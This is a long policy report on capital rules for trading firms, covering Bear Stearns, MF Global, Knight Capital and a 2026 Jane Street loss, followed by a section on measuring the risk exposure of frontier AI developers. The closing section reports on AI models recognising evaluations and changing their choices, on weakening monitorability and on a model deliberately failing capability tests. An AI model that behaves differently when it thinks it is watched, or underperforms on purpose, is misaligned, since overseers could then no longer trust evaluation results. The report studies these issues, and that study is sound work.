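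The same group therefore fails one test by $800m and passes the other with $237m to spare. Under consolidation, the owners' own money must cover the group's risks, wherever in the group that money is held. The group capital test checks whether the parent has paid for its investments without borrowing. It doesn't measure market risk, so it depends on other rules to measure the risk in each subsidiary. If Firm M moved most of its positions to an unregulated affiliate under the same UK parent, consolidation would still count them, so it is the better choice for a group that trades through many companies. For a simple group with one trading firm, the group capital test gives most of the same protection at lower cost.

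The US places a broader duty on companies that own banks, but not on those that own only a trading firm. A bank holding company must serve as a "source of strength" for its banks, which means being able to give them financial help when they are in distress. The Federal Reserve wrote this into its rules in 1984, but a federal appeals court held in 1990 that the Fed lacked the power to make a parent pay. The Supreme Court overturned that decision on procedural grounds without settling whether the Fed had that power. Congress put the duty into law in 2010. Regulators, not the bank's creditors, enforce it, and a parent that owns little besides its bank can't provide much help.

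For brokers, the US relies more on stopping parents from taking money out. After Drexel failed, the SEC tightened its limits on withdrawals, including loans to affiliates. A broker must give two business days' notice before withdrawing more than 30% of its excess net capital within 30 days. Firm M has net capital of $310m under the American rule. If its minimum were $240m, its excess would be $70m, and it would have to give notice before withdrawing more than $21m. It would also need the SEC's approval to withdraw more than about $62m, because that would leave its net capital below a quarter of its haircuts, or about $248m. The SEC can block large withdrawals for up to 20 business days if they might endanger the firm.

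These limits protect money that is already in the firm, and the regulator can enforce them against a company it supervises. They don't oblige the parent to add more money. A parent can also avoid them by keeping the firm's surplus small from the start and having the firm pay out profits as it earns them. In the UK, the requirement to get the FCA's permission before returning capital serves a similar purpose.

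### The SEC's bargain with the investment banks

In the early 2000s, no American regulator supervised the largest independent investment banks as whole groups. The SEC supervised their brokers but had no authority over their holding companies or many of their derivatives businesses. The EU was about to require foreign groups to show that a home regulator supervised the whole group. Groups that couldn't show this might face extra capital charges in Europe or have to create a separate European holding company.

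In 2004 the SEC offered these groups the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, which let a large broker use its own models instead of the fixed haircuts if its holding company agreed to group-wide supervision. The broker needed at least $1bn of capital before deductions for market and credit risk, and at least $500m after them. It had to notify the SEC if its capital before those deductions fell below $5bn.

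For market risk, the broker multiplied its ten-day value at risk by at least three. On the figures used earlier, this would cut Firm M's deduction from $990m to about $221m, before any further charges. The SEC expected deductions to fall substantially. The new method also let brokers count some unsecured debts and hard-to-sell securities that the standard rule excluded. The SEC acknowledged that this weakened the rule's protection against cash shortages, but expected the high minimum amounts and better risk controls to compensate.

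In return, the holding company had to report its finances and risks, open its books to SEC examiners, and calculate its capital every month using the Basel standards for banks. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), each group had to keep capital equal to at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets and enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. It could not count assets held in regulated subsidiaries towards the needs of the rest of the group, because the subsidiaries' regulators would probably refuse to release those assets in a crisis.

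Seven groups joined. The Federal Reserve already supervised Citigroup and JPMorgan, so the SEC directly supervised the other five, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. By the end of 2007 those five had combined assets of more than $4 trillion. The SEC office that monitored them had about 13 staff, and another seven people carried out inspections.

### The collapse of Bear Stearns

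Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and had invested heavily in securities backed by mortgages. It had about $33 of assets for every dollar of equity, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its shareholders. In June 2007, two hedge funds it managed collapsed after losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit).

Bear prepared for trouble more thoroughly than the SEC required. From late 2006 it replaced much of its unsecured borrowing with loans secured on its assets, and it tested whether it could survive 60 days of stress without assuming that new secured loans would always be available. It raised its liquid assets from $7.6bn in May 2007 to $21bn in early March 2008, when it was required to hold $5bn.

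In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash. Clients withdrew their balances, and lenders refused to renew even short-term loans secured on high-quality bonds worth more than the loan. If a borrower goes bankrupt, a secured lender should be able to recover its money by selling the bonds, but it may have to sell in a falling market, and refusing to renew an overnight loan is easier. By Thursday evening Bear had about $2bn of liquid assets. On Friday the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided it with emergency funding through JPMorgan, and on Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy it with more support from the New York Fed.

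According to the figures Bear gave the SEC, the holding company and both its brokers had more than the required capital throughout that week. The holding company could not help the brokers because it was itself losing funding. The guarantee that reassured Bear's trading partners, the strongest form of parent support, came from a new parent, JPMorgan. JPMorgan was a far larger bank that could borrow from the central bank and did not depend on Bear to survive.

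On the day Lehman failed in September 2008, Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. A week later, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley won approval to become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. That left none of the five as an independent investment bank under the SEC's direct supervision.

### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General concluded that the programme had failed in its mission to spot weaknesses and respond quickly to them. SEC staff had noticed many of Bear's problems and done little about them. They knew before Bear joined that its mortgage holdings had grown for years and exceeded its own limits, but they made no effort to get Bear to reduce them. They also knew that Bear's risk managers were understaffed, sometimes lacked mortgage expertise, and sat so close to the traders that their independence was doubtful. Some of Bear's models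 did not reflect changes in the mortgage market.

The SEC had also approved four of the five groups, including Bear, before finishing its inspections of them. It let the groups' internal auditors do work that the rule reserved for external auditors, and it set no leverage limit. The SEC's Office of Inspector General made 26 recommendations, and SEC managers accepted 21.

The most useful finding for other supervisors is that SEC staff acted as though they couldn't ask Bear for more capital while its capital ratio stayed above 10%. The economist Albert Kyle, who advised on the audit, found no sign that the SEC had pressed Bear to raise equity before March 2008. Investors already saw more risk in the firm. A ten-year bond that Bear had recently sold at 3.62 percentage points above the yield on US government bonds was trading at 4.60 points above it by March. The Inspector General recommended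 treating such signs as a reason to demand more capital, even from a group that met its formal requirement.

People still disagree about why Bear failed. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, called it a run on a well-capitalised firm. A former head of the SEC division that supervised brokers blamed too little capital and too much debt. The Inspector General did not try to determine the cause but thought it entirely possible that low capital had made lenders unwilling to lend. The two explanations are compatible. Bear ran out of cash first, but its lenders had more reason to leave because they doubted that $1 of equity could support $33 of mortgages and other assets.

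The programme cut the brokers' capital charges and failed to add a leverage limit for the group, but it did not remove a limit that had been restraining Bear's parent. Critics have also blamed it for abolishing a 15-to-1 limit on debt. That limit was one of two options under the old rule, and the large brokers had used the other, which was based on what customers owed them. It also applied to the broker, while the 33-to-1 ratio was measured at the holding company. Some of the same groups had been about as leveraged in the late 1990s.

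When SEC chairman Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008, he said that "voluntary regulation does not work", because groups could leave whenever they liked. That was a real weakness, but a group that left would have lost its lower capital charges and faced problems in Europe, so the SEC had more bargaining power than Cox's account implies. According to the audit, SEC staff seldom used that power, so a mandatory programme run the same way might well have failed too.

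### Whether to keep the capital in each subsidiary

After 2008, many supervisors decided that a parent's promises were not enough and required international banks to keep more capital and cash in each country. Banks object that money held in one subsidiary is hard to move to another that needs it. Suppose a group owns Firm M and one other trading firm, and has $1,000m to absorb losses. If each firm holds $500m and Firm M loses $580m, Firm M is $80m short even though the other firm's $500m is untouched. If the parent holds all the money, it can cover the loss, provided it chooses to and can send the money in time.

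Lehman's London subsidiary shows why supervisors are reluctant to rely on the second arrangement. The group collected its companies' spare cash in New York each evening and sent it back in the morning. When the parent filed for bankruptcy, the subsidiary's administrators said about $8bn had gone to New York and not come back. A supervisor in London cannot make an American parent return money, but it has to deal with the local creditors.

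A group can do better by dividing the money between the firms and the parent. If each of the two firms holds $400m and the parent keeps $200m under a secured support agreement, Firm M can absorb its $580m loss with $20m to spare. The group could also survive if both firms lost $500m each on the same day. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, applies a similar approach to the largest banks. Its 2015 standard requires a major foreign subsidiary to hold loss-absorbing capital and debt equal to 75% to 90% of what it would need as an independent bank. The parent can send the rest where losses occur.

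Some rules are much more flexible. Under EU bank rules, a supervisor can waive a subsidiary's own capital requirement if its parent is in the same country and guarantees its commitments, and nothing prevents capital from moving quickly between them. This is reasonable when one supervisor and one legal system cover both companies. When a group operates across borders, each supervisor has reason to keep money in its own country as soon as the group looks weak, and if they all do so, the parent has no money left to send to a subsidiary that needs it.

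The objection is strongest for a group whose subsidiaries lose money at different times. Trading firms in one group often use the same strategies and borrow from the same banks, so a market shock may hit all of them together. If both firms in the example lost $580m, the group would be $160m short wherever it kept its capital. Cash is a more serious problem, because margin calls can come in one country in the morning and in another that afternoon. A trading group therefore has a stronger case for keeping some of its liquid assets free to move than for holding less capital in each firm.

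If Firm M is almost all that its parent owns, the group has almost nowhere else to use its capital, so it loses little by keeping it in Firm M. The FCA would then be safer requiring Firm M to be funded with shares and long-term loans than accepting the parent's guarantee.

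## Supervising the firm between reports and acting when capital runs short

UK trading firms report their capital to the FCA every quarter, and US brokers report theirs every month. Because a firm's position can change completely between reports, supervisors require the firm to test its own capital, warn them when it runs low, and plan how it would close. A trading firm can also lose its capital within an hour, too quickly for any report, so supervisors rely on automatic limits and the banks that lend to the firm to address that risk.

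### What the firm must work out for itself

At least once a year, a UK trading firm must estimate how much capital it needs to survive the risks it actually runs, and how much it would need to close down in an orderly way. Its individual requirement is the highest of those two estimates and the formula amount. Firm M's formula amount is $663m, which includes $20m for failures in its systems. Suppose the firm concludes that a software fault could cost it $120m. It adds the missing $100m, so its estimate for surviving its risks is $763m. Closing down would take $680m if the bad day described earlier happened during the wind-down. Its requirement is therefore $763m.

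Firms make these estimates with stress tests, in which they calculate the loss from a severe but plausible event. Firm M's bad day, when its long positions fell by 10% and its short ones rose by 5%, is one such event. A reverse stress test starts from the firm's failure and works back to what could cause it. Firm M would lose all $1,000m of its equity if its long positions fell by 15% and its short ones rose by 11%. Its managers must then judge how likely that is and what they could do about it.

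A good stress test also covers cash. Suppose Firm M has already posted $400m of its $900m in cash as collateral. If its lenders demanded the full $580m after the bad day, it would be $80m short that afternoon, even though it still had $420m of equity. The UK's basic liquidity rule would not prevent this, because it requires liquid assets worth only a third of the fixed-cost floor, or $33m for Firm M. The firm has to work out in its own assessment how much more it needs.

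The firm chooses its own scenarios, and it has the same reason to pick mild ones as to pick a risk model that understates its risk. The FCA therefore reviews the assessment and can demand extra capital, called a supervisory add-on. If the FCA thought the software fault could cost $300m, it could raise Firm M's requirement to $943m. Add-ons suit risks that formulas miss, such as weak controls or positions that many other firms also hold. But they depend on judgement, so firms can dispute them and cautious supervisors may hesitate to use them, as SEC staff did with Bear Stearns.

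### From early warning to closure

UK rules set three capital levels at which a firm must contact the FCA immediately. The table shows how much Firm M would have to lose to reach each one if its positions stayed the same. The parent's loan can meet at most a quarter of the requirement, so Firm M would reach each level after smaller losses than if the whole loan counted.

| Level | Usable capital | Firm M's loss | Usual response |
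|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning: 110% of the individual requirement | $839m | $371m | The FCA asks for explanations and more frequent figures |
| Individual requirement | $763m | $428m | The firm stops optional payments to its owners and presents a recovery plan; the FCA may restrict new business |
| Wind-down trigger: the fixed-cost floor, unless the FCA sets another amount | $100m | $925m | The firm starts closing unless it has a credible rescue |

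These steps work best when a firm declines slowly. On its bad day, Firm M would fall below the first two levels before the market closed. The third level comes too late for a trading firm, because $100m is far below the $680m that Firm M might need in order to close. The FCA would do better to set the trigger near $680m.

The American levels are closer together. If Firm M clears its own trades and its minimum net capital is the $240m calculated earlier, it must notify FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, once its net capital falls below $360m. It may not expand if the shortfall lasts more than 15 business days. Below $300m, it must also notify the SEC and, if the shortfall lasts that long, shrink its business. Below $240m, it must stop trading except to reduce its positions. With net capital of $310m, Firm M would already be under the first restriction.

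Supervisors restrict a weak firm's business partly because its owners have a reason to gamble. Suppose Firm M is down to $75m of equity and the parent's $300m loan. On an even $600m bet, the parent could win $600m but lose only $375m, because other creditors would bear the remaining $225m. A ban on new positions prevents such a bet but also removes a market maker's income, so a supervisor who imposes one early may cause the firm to fail.

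A wind-down plan should make a firm's closure less chaotic. It lists the positions to sell first, the staff who must stay, the banks and clearing houses the firm needs until it closes, and the cost of closing. Supervisors can compare that cost with the firm's capital, but they seldom learn whether the rest of the plan works until the firm uses it.

### MF Global and a capital demand that came late

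MF Global, an American firm, dealt in both securities and futures, so several regulators shared its oversight. Regulators of such firms rely on reports between inspections. CME Group, an exchange operator that examines US futures brokers, must inspect each one on site at least every 18 months, according to Katten's *Five Takeaways From FIA's Webinar On The CME FRS Exam Process (Video)* (2026). Many brokers are inspected about once a year. MF Global built its most dangerous position and failed within 14 months.

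*Testimony Before the Committee on Agriculture* (Luparello, 2011) gave Congress FINRA's account of the case. In September 2010, MF Global began financing European government bonds with loans that ended on the day the bonds matured. Accounting rules treated this as a sale, so the bonds disappeared from the balance sheet, although the firm would still lose money if a government defaulted. FINRA had been asking brokers about European debt since the spring, and late that September MF Global replied that it had none. The reply was consistent with the accounting rules, but it delayed FINRA in finding the risk.

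FINRA staff discovered the position, which came to about $7.6bn, through a footnote in accounts MF Global filed on 31 May 2011. From mid-June, FINRA and the exchange responsible for checking the firm's capital argued that the firm needed to hold capital against the bonds. SEC guidance exempted similar transactions in US government bonds but not in other countries' bonds, and the SEC agreed with FINRA. The firm appealed directly to the SEC and gave way only in late August. It then added capital and corrected its July report to show a shortfall of $150m.

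In September FINRA began requiring MF Global to report its capital, positions, and profits and losses weekly. In the week of 24 October the firm's share price fell, a rating agency downgraded it, and lenders and customers began to leave. By the end of the week FINRA and SEC staff were in its offices, hoping that another company would buy it. Sale talks ended when a shortfall appeared in the customer money that the futures business should have kept separate. MF Global filed for bankruptcy on 31 October. The Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform* attributes the failure to a run by customers and the firm's inability to meet margin calls on the European debt.

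The regulators were right about the capital, but they did not prevail until more than eleven months after the first trades. Prevailing earlier might not have saved the firm, because a 2% fall in the price of $7.6bn of bonds would cost $152m, about as much as the whole shortfall. None of the governments concerned defaulted on these bonds, so MF Global's immediate problem was finding cash until the bonds matured.

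The capital demand may also have hurt confidence, because the futures regulator published the shortfall on its website. This is a reason for supervisors to act early, while a firm can still raise money quietly. To act early, they need to see positions that accounting rules leave off the balance sheet, and Luparello told Congress that FINRA was developing a report to show them. MF Global's records had been hard to reconcile in its last days, and FINRA also wanted brokers' contracts to require banks and clearing agencies to keep sending transaction data after a failure.

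### Knight Capital and the limits of end-of-day capital

A firm that meets its capital requirement one evening can fall far below it by mid-morning the next day. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened at Knight Capital.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not retested the function. On 1 August the missed server therefore kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled.

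In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. They left Knight with long positions of about $3.5bn and short positions of about $3.15bn, on which it eventually lost more than $460m. If the whole loss had fallen within those 45 minutes, Knight would have lost about $10m a minute, a rate that would use up the $310m Firm M has left after haircuts in about half an hour.

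Firm M would break the American capital rule much sooner, because haircuts apply as soon as a firm acquires a position. The haircut on Knight's unwanted shares would be $866m. If Firm M built up the same positions at a steady rate, its haircuts would rise by about $19m a minute and use up the $310m in 16 minutes, even if prices didn't move. Under daily reporting, its supervisor would find out that evening.

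Only an automatic limit works quickly enough. An SEC rule that took effect in 2011 requires brokers with direct access to markets to block orders that would exceed preset capital limits. Knight had a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to the system sending the orders, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. A working limit of $100m would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds, at the average pace at which the positions grew. The loss would have been about $7m if it had stayed in the same proportion to the positions.

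Knight's staff also missed chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the old function, but the firm had not set them up as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The main risk screen showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the problem to them.

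Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set its prices and lost nearly $7.5m. The firm fixed that system without checking whether others could send mistaken orders. An accident like this is a good reason for a capital add-on, which the supervisor could keep in place until the firm had repaired its controls everywhere. Knight eventually settled with the SEC for $12m, far less than the later failure had cost it.

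### When the bank tries to stop a client's orders

If a trading firm's own limits fail, its bank may have to limit the trades it is guaranteeing. In the February 2026 speech, Jackson explained that the bank can stop all the orders at once only if they pass through its systems. For orders that the firm sends directly to an exchange, the bank has to rely on controls at the firm and the exchange.

A bank can set limits for its client at some exchanges, but they are often crude. Some count every order without netting purchases against sales, so a firm that buys $500m of a share and sells $500m of it uses up $1,000m of its limit with no position left. Banks also tend to set limits that add up to more than they would accept in total, so that the client can trade freely. A bank willing to carry $500m might allow $200m at each of five exchanges, and the client could then reach $1,000m without exceeding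 any single limit.

The alternative is to add up trades after they happen. The delay before anyone acts, which Jackson calls the response gap, often runs to minutes and can reach hours where other brokers pass trades to the bank only at the end of the day. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148m a minute, so a bank that took five minutes to react would have guaranteed another $740m of them.

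Stopping the orders is harder than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, because the bank has to contact the trading firm and may also have to use separate emergency stops at several exchanges. Jackson compares the bank to someone whose flat is flooding from a burst pipe upstairs and who can only hope that the neighbour is at home. UK and EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately, but cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. Cancelling can also leave a firm worse off if the firm has bought shares and not yet sold others as a hedge, so a bank that suspects a false alarm has reason to hesitate.

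Jackson wants banks to list every route by which a client can trade, decide in advance who may stop the trading, and rehearse stopping it. Orders already travel at close to the speed of light and can't get much faster, so banks now have a chance to catch up. That is a reasonable expectation for simple products such as shares. But trading firms are also adding direct connections to more counterparties, and it takes longer to work out the risk of options or of positions spread across several products.

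*FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that the FCA had found similar failures in wholesale banks' trading controls, some of which led to unintended positions. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) lists controls on algorithmic trading among its key areas for the year.

### Supervising trading firms through their banks

A supervisor may have no authority over a trading group's foreign affiliates, but it can tell the banks it supervises how to deal with them. Banks already protect themselves by demanding margin. If a bank lends against Firm M's $4,000m of shares and requires 15% margin, prices can fall by 15% before the loan exceeds the value of the shares. Raising the margin to 20% makes the bank safer but requires Firm M to post another $200m in cash. If several banks do this in a falling market, their clients have to sell, which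 lowers prices further and leads to more margin calls.

Banks can set sensible margins only if they know what else a client owns. In 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed after building large positions in the same few shares through several banks, none of which knew the full amount. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5bn. Banks have since tied the credit they offer hedge funds to how much those funds disclose, but Jackson found that some banks' definitions left out trading firms. Jackson wants banks to get at least as much information from trading firms as from hedge funds, and to check how trading firms test and install new software.

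The Bank of England's *International banks supervision 2026 priorities* said in January that banks had improved their end-of-day monitoring but still needed to base risk decisions on better client disclosure. KPMG's summary of the priorities (2026) adds that growing exposures during the day had revealed weaknesses at some banks serving electronic market makers.

Supervisors also limit how much a bank may risk on one client. The standard UK limit is 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital (its two best-quality layers) or £130m, whichever is higher. Banks can currently exceed this limit on trading positions by up to 500% of Tier 1. *PRA scraps trading book excess allowance and caps third-party exposures* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the PRA will cap such exposures at 85% of Tier 1 from January 2028. For a bank with £10bn of Tier 1 capital, the cap would be £8.5bn, down from more than £50bn. The bank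 must also hold extra capital against the part above the standard limit. It will no longer be able to use its own models to measure exposures from lending securities or lending against them, which are among the main services banks sell to trading firms.

The new cap is a clear improvement, but it does little about a runaway algorithm because the rules exempt most exposures that arise from the ordinary settlement of securities trades. It also doesn't limit a trading firm's total borrowing, since a firm can borrow up to the limit at each of several banks. Trading firms are valuable clients, so a bank that asks awkward questions may lose business to one that doesn't. The supervisor can offset this by asking every bank the same questions and adding up the answers.

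### Jane Street's loss in July 2026

Jane Street's loss of about $15bn in July 2026 was a large test of these arrangements. According to Bloomberg, it was the firm's first losing month in about a decade. The firm's net trading revenue for the year was still more than $40bn, which IBTimes UK says runs through July and includes the loss. If both figures use the same measure, Jane Street had made about $55bn by the end of June.

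Accounts of the cause differ. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributed the whole loss to Jane Street's exposure to the AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness. Bloomberg's source said bad bets on Asian shares also contributed. eFinancialCareers, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the loss on the hedge fund at up to $7bn and linked the rest to Jane Street reducing its other AI-related holdings. The more detailed accounts are more convincing, and in all of them much of the loss came from investments rather than from quoting prices to other traders.

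Jane Street kept trading and could still borrow. In August it sold $14.6bn of bonds to investors including Pimco and Fidelity, partly to replace older loans. This is good evidence that a large cushion of owners' money can absorb an enormous loss. But the cushion included exceptional profits from the same year, and a firm that suffered such a loss after a poor year might not have survived. The published figures do not show which of the group's companies lost the money or how close any of them came to its minimum capital, so the episode is weak evidence on whether the required minimum is high enough. The Asian positions also lost value gradually, according to IBTimes UK, which gave the firm time that Knight did not have.

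The firm's response also had a downside for markets. In an internal note quoted by Bloomberg, a Jane Street partner said the firm had closed much of its risk in the areas where it lost money and had reduced risk in other strategies. That was prudent for one firm, but if several large market makers did the same in one week, other investors would find it harder to trade, even if none of the firms had failed.

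The Bank of England had warned of part of this danger in July. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that hedge funds had borrowed much more to invest in shares, which created risks for the banks lending to them. In August the SEC subpoenaed several large banks about Situational Awareness's trading and borrowing. On 21 September the Financial Times reported that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were questioning banks about their exposures to large trading firms. Reuters could not immediately verify that report, according to its summary in the Business Times, *Jane Street’s US$15 billion loss prompts Fed, BoE scrutiny*.

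The central banks reportedly asked about the trading firms' appetite for risk, how the banks' exposures changed during the day, and how well their controls worked. Jackson had asked banks much the same questions in February. Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures* says that the inquiry also covered Citadel Securities, and that JPMorgan had stopped lending to Situational Awareness while other large banks continued to serve it. If supervisors judge the risks too great, they can make the banks hold more liquid assets, according to *Handelsjättens miljardsmäll får centralbankerna att agera* on the Swedish news site Realtid.

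The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that recent market stress had spread little from one market to another, but warned that heavily indebted investors could pass losses to their banks in a severe crisis. The PRA published its new cap on exposures to a single client the same month, but this was not a response to Jane Street, because the PRA had first proposed changing the limit in October 2024. Neither central bank appears to have announced new requirements by early December as a result of its questions.

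## Measuring the risk exposure of a frontier AI developer

A capital rule for trading firms starts from a list of positions, most of which have a market price. A frontier AI developer has no such list, and its main risks have no price: its models could do something harmful that nobody intended, or help a person who means harm. To scale a developer's obligations to its risk, a supervisor would need another measure of exposure in place of a figure like Firm M's $7,600m of long and short positions.

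A measure of an AI developer's risk exposure should be something an outsider can count, and it should rise when the possible harm rises. It should add up across the company's models, so that splitting one deployment into two doesn't change the total. The company should not be able to lower the figure without lowering the risk. No candidate measure for AI meets these requirements as well as the gross value of a share portfolio, which is easy to count, add up and audit, and rises roughly with the loss a market-making firm could suffer.

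### Training compute

Existing laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*), while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold based on the model's capabilities, but the two state laws don't explicitly provide for this.

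Compute is fairly easy to count. Suppose a company, Developer D, trains its main model on 100,000 chips for 145 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the total is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An auditor could check this total against chip purchases and electricity bills. The developer can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

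The link between compute and harm is much weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research shows that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators chose that number as a rough stand-in for the next generation of models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Although OpenAI almost certainly trained o1-mini with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, it beat many leading models at mathematics and programming.

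More recent evidence comes from an 11-week study of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. A requirement based on training compute would not have reflected that acceleration.

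The total also depends on what counts as training. Suppose Developer D uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the final training run of a smaller model, 2 × 10²⁵ to generate training data with an older model, and 1 × 10²⁵ to repeat work lost in a crash. The total is below 10²⁶ without the last two and 1.25 × 10²⁶ with them. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as a model that keeps learning after its release, or one whose design another model discovered. They expect some developers to exploit such ambiguities to stay below a threshold.

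More models also pass a fixed threshold each year. Sexton cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and projections of 239 models above 10²⁶ by 2030. This makes it harder to decide which developers to cover, but a requirement that rose smoothly with compute would not need a threshold. A bigger problem for such a requirement is that a developer's total training compute includes retired models, and stays the same whether the developer is running one copy of a model or a million.

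### Compute used to run models

A supervisor could instead count the compute a developer uses to run its models. As a rule of thumb, a model needs two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (one of the numbers it learned in training) to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. If Developer D's model uses 200bn parameters and produces 10 trillion tokens a day, running it takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. After about four months, Developer D has used as much compute running the model as training it.

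This measure rises when more copies of a model are running and when each copy spends longer on a problem. Spending longer improves the results of models like o1. The measure also includes teams of small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan question whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

But the compute used to run models measures activity rather than danger, and a model can use as much compute helping with homework as breaking into a network. Like the trading-volume factor in the UK capital rules, it could be a small supplement to a better measure. It would still miss developers that publish their models for anyone to download, because users run those models on their own machines.

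### Tested capability

Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to gauge possible harm. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and by nearly 80% between quarterly reports, so an annual test would soon be out of date.

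Hours are easier to interpret than points on a benchmark, but a model with a 20-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a 10-hour horizon. The estimates are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a requirement rose in proportion to the horizon, it would be about 13 times as high at the top of that range as at the bottom.

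One figure can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task-length benchmarks overstate what models can do in real work. OpenAI's internal figures support this. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A 27-hour horizon would suggest a much higher rate.

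However, a 50% success rate is a poor choice for measuring exposure. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts, and running a model again can be cheap. The failures that Naam describes reduce a model's usefulness more than they reduce its danger.

Capability can also jump from one model to the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and the test did not show that they could evade a capable security team. Even so, an exposure measure based on this test would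 have gone from zero to its maximum without warning.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous capability brings extra obligations, a developer has a reason not to look for one. A trading firm can understate the risk of its positions, but it cannot avoid the capital charge by not counting its shares. Outside testers would reduce this problem if they had enough access to the model.

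According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has also suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to help set the pace of AI development. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to calculate, but OpenAI's figures cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, and much of the improvement in models like o1 comes later.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a share's price doesn't change because a supervisor is checking it. AISI ran an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,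 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic therefore looked for cases where this suspicion affected one of the model's choices, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the slightly older Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without such an estimate, a supervisor cannot correct the test result.

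An OpenAI study of six models found that they respected warnings less often in a test than in comparable real use, with gaps of 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the common worry that models behave better when they think they are being watched. The gaps may partly be because the models misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

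OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. Test results can therefore help a supervisor decide which model needs more attention. They are less suitable for setting a requirement in proportion to risk, because they can overstate or understate it. A multiplier like the one applied to value at risk would guard against understated risk, but nobody knows how large it should be.

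The OpenAI study measured what models choose to do rather than what they can do. But a model that recognised a capability test could also deliberately fail it, which would directly lower its measured exposure.

### Autonomy and reach

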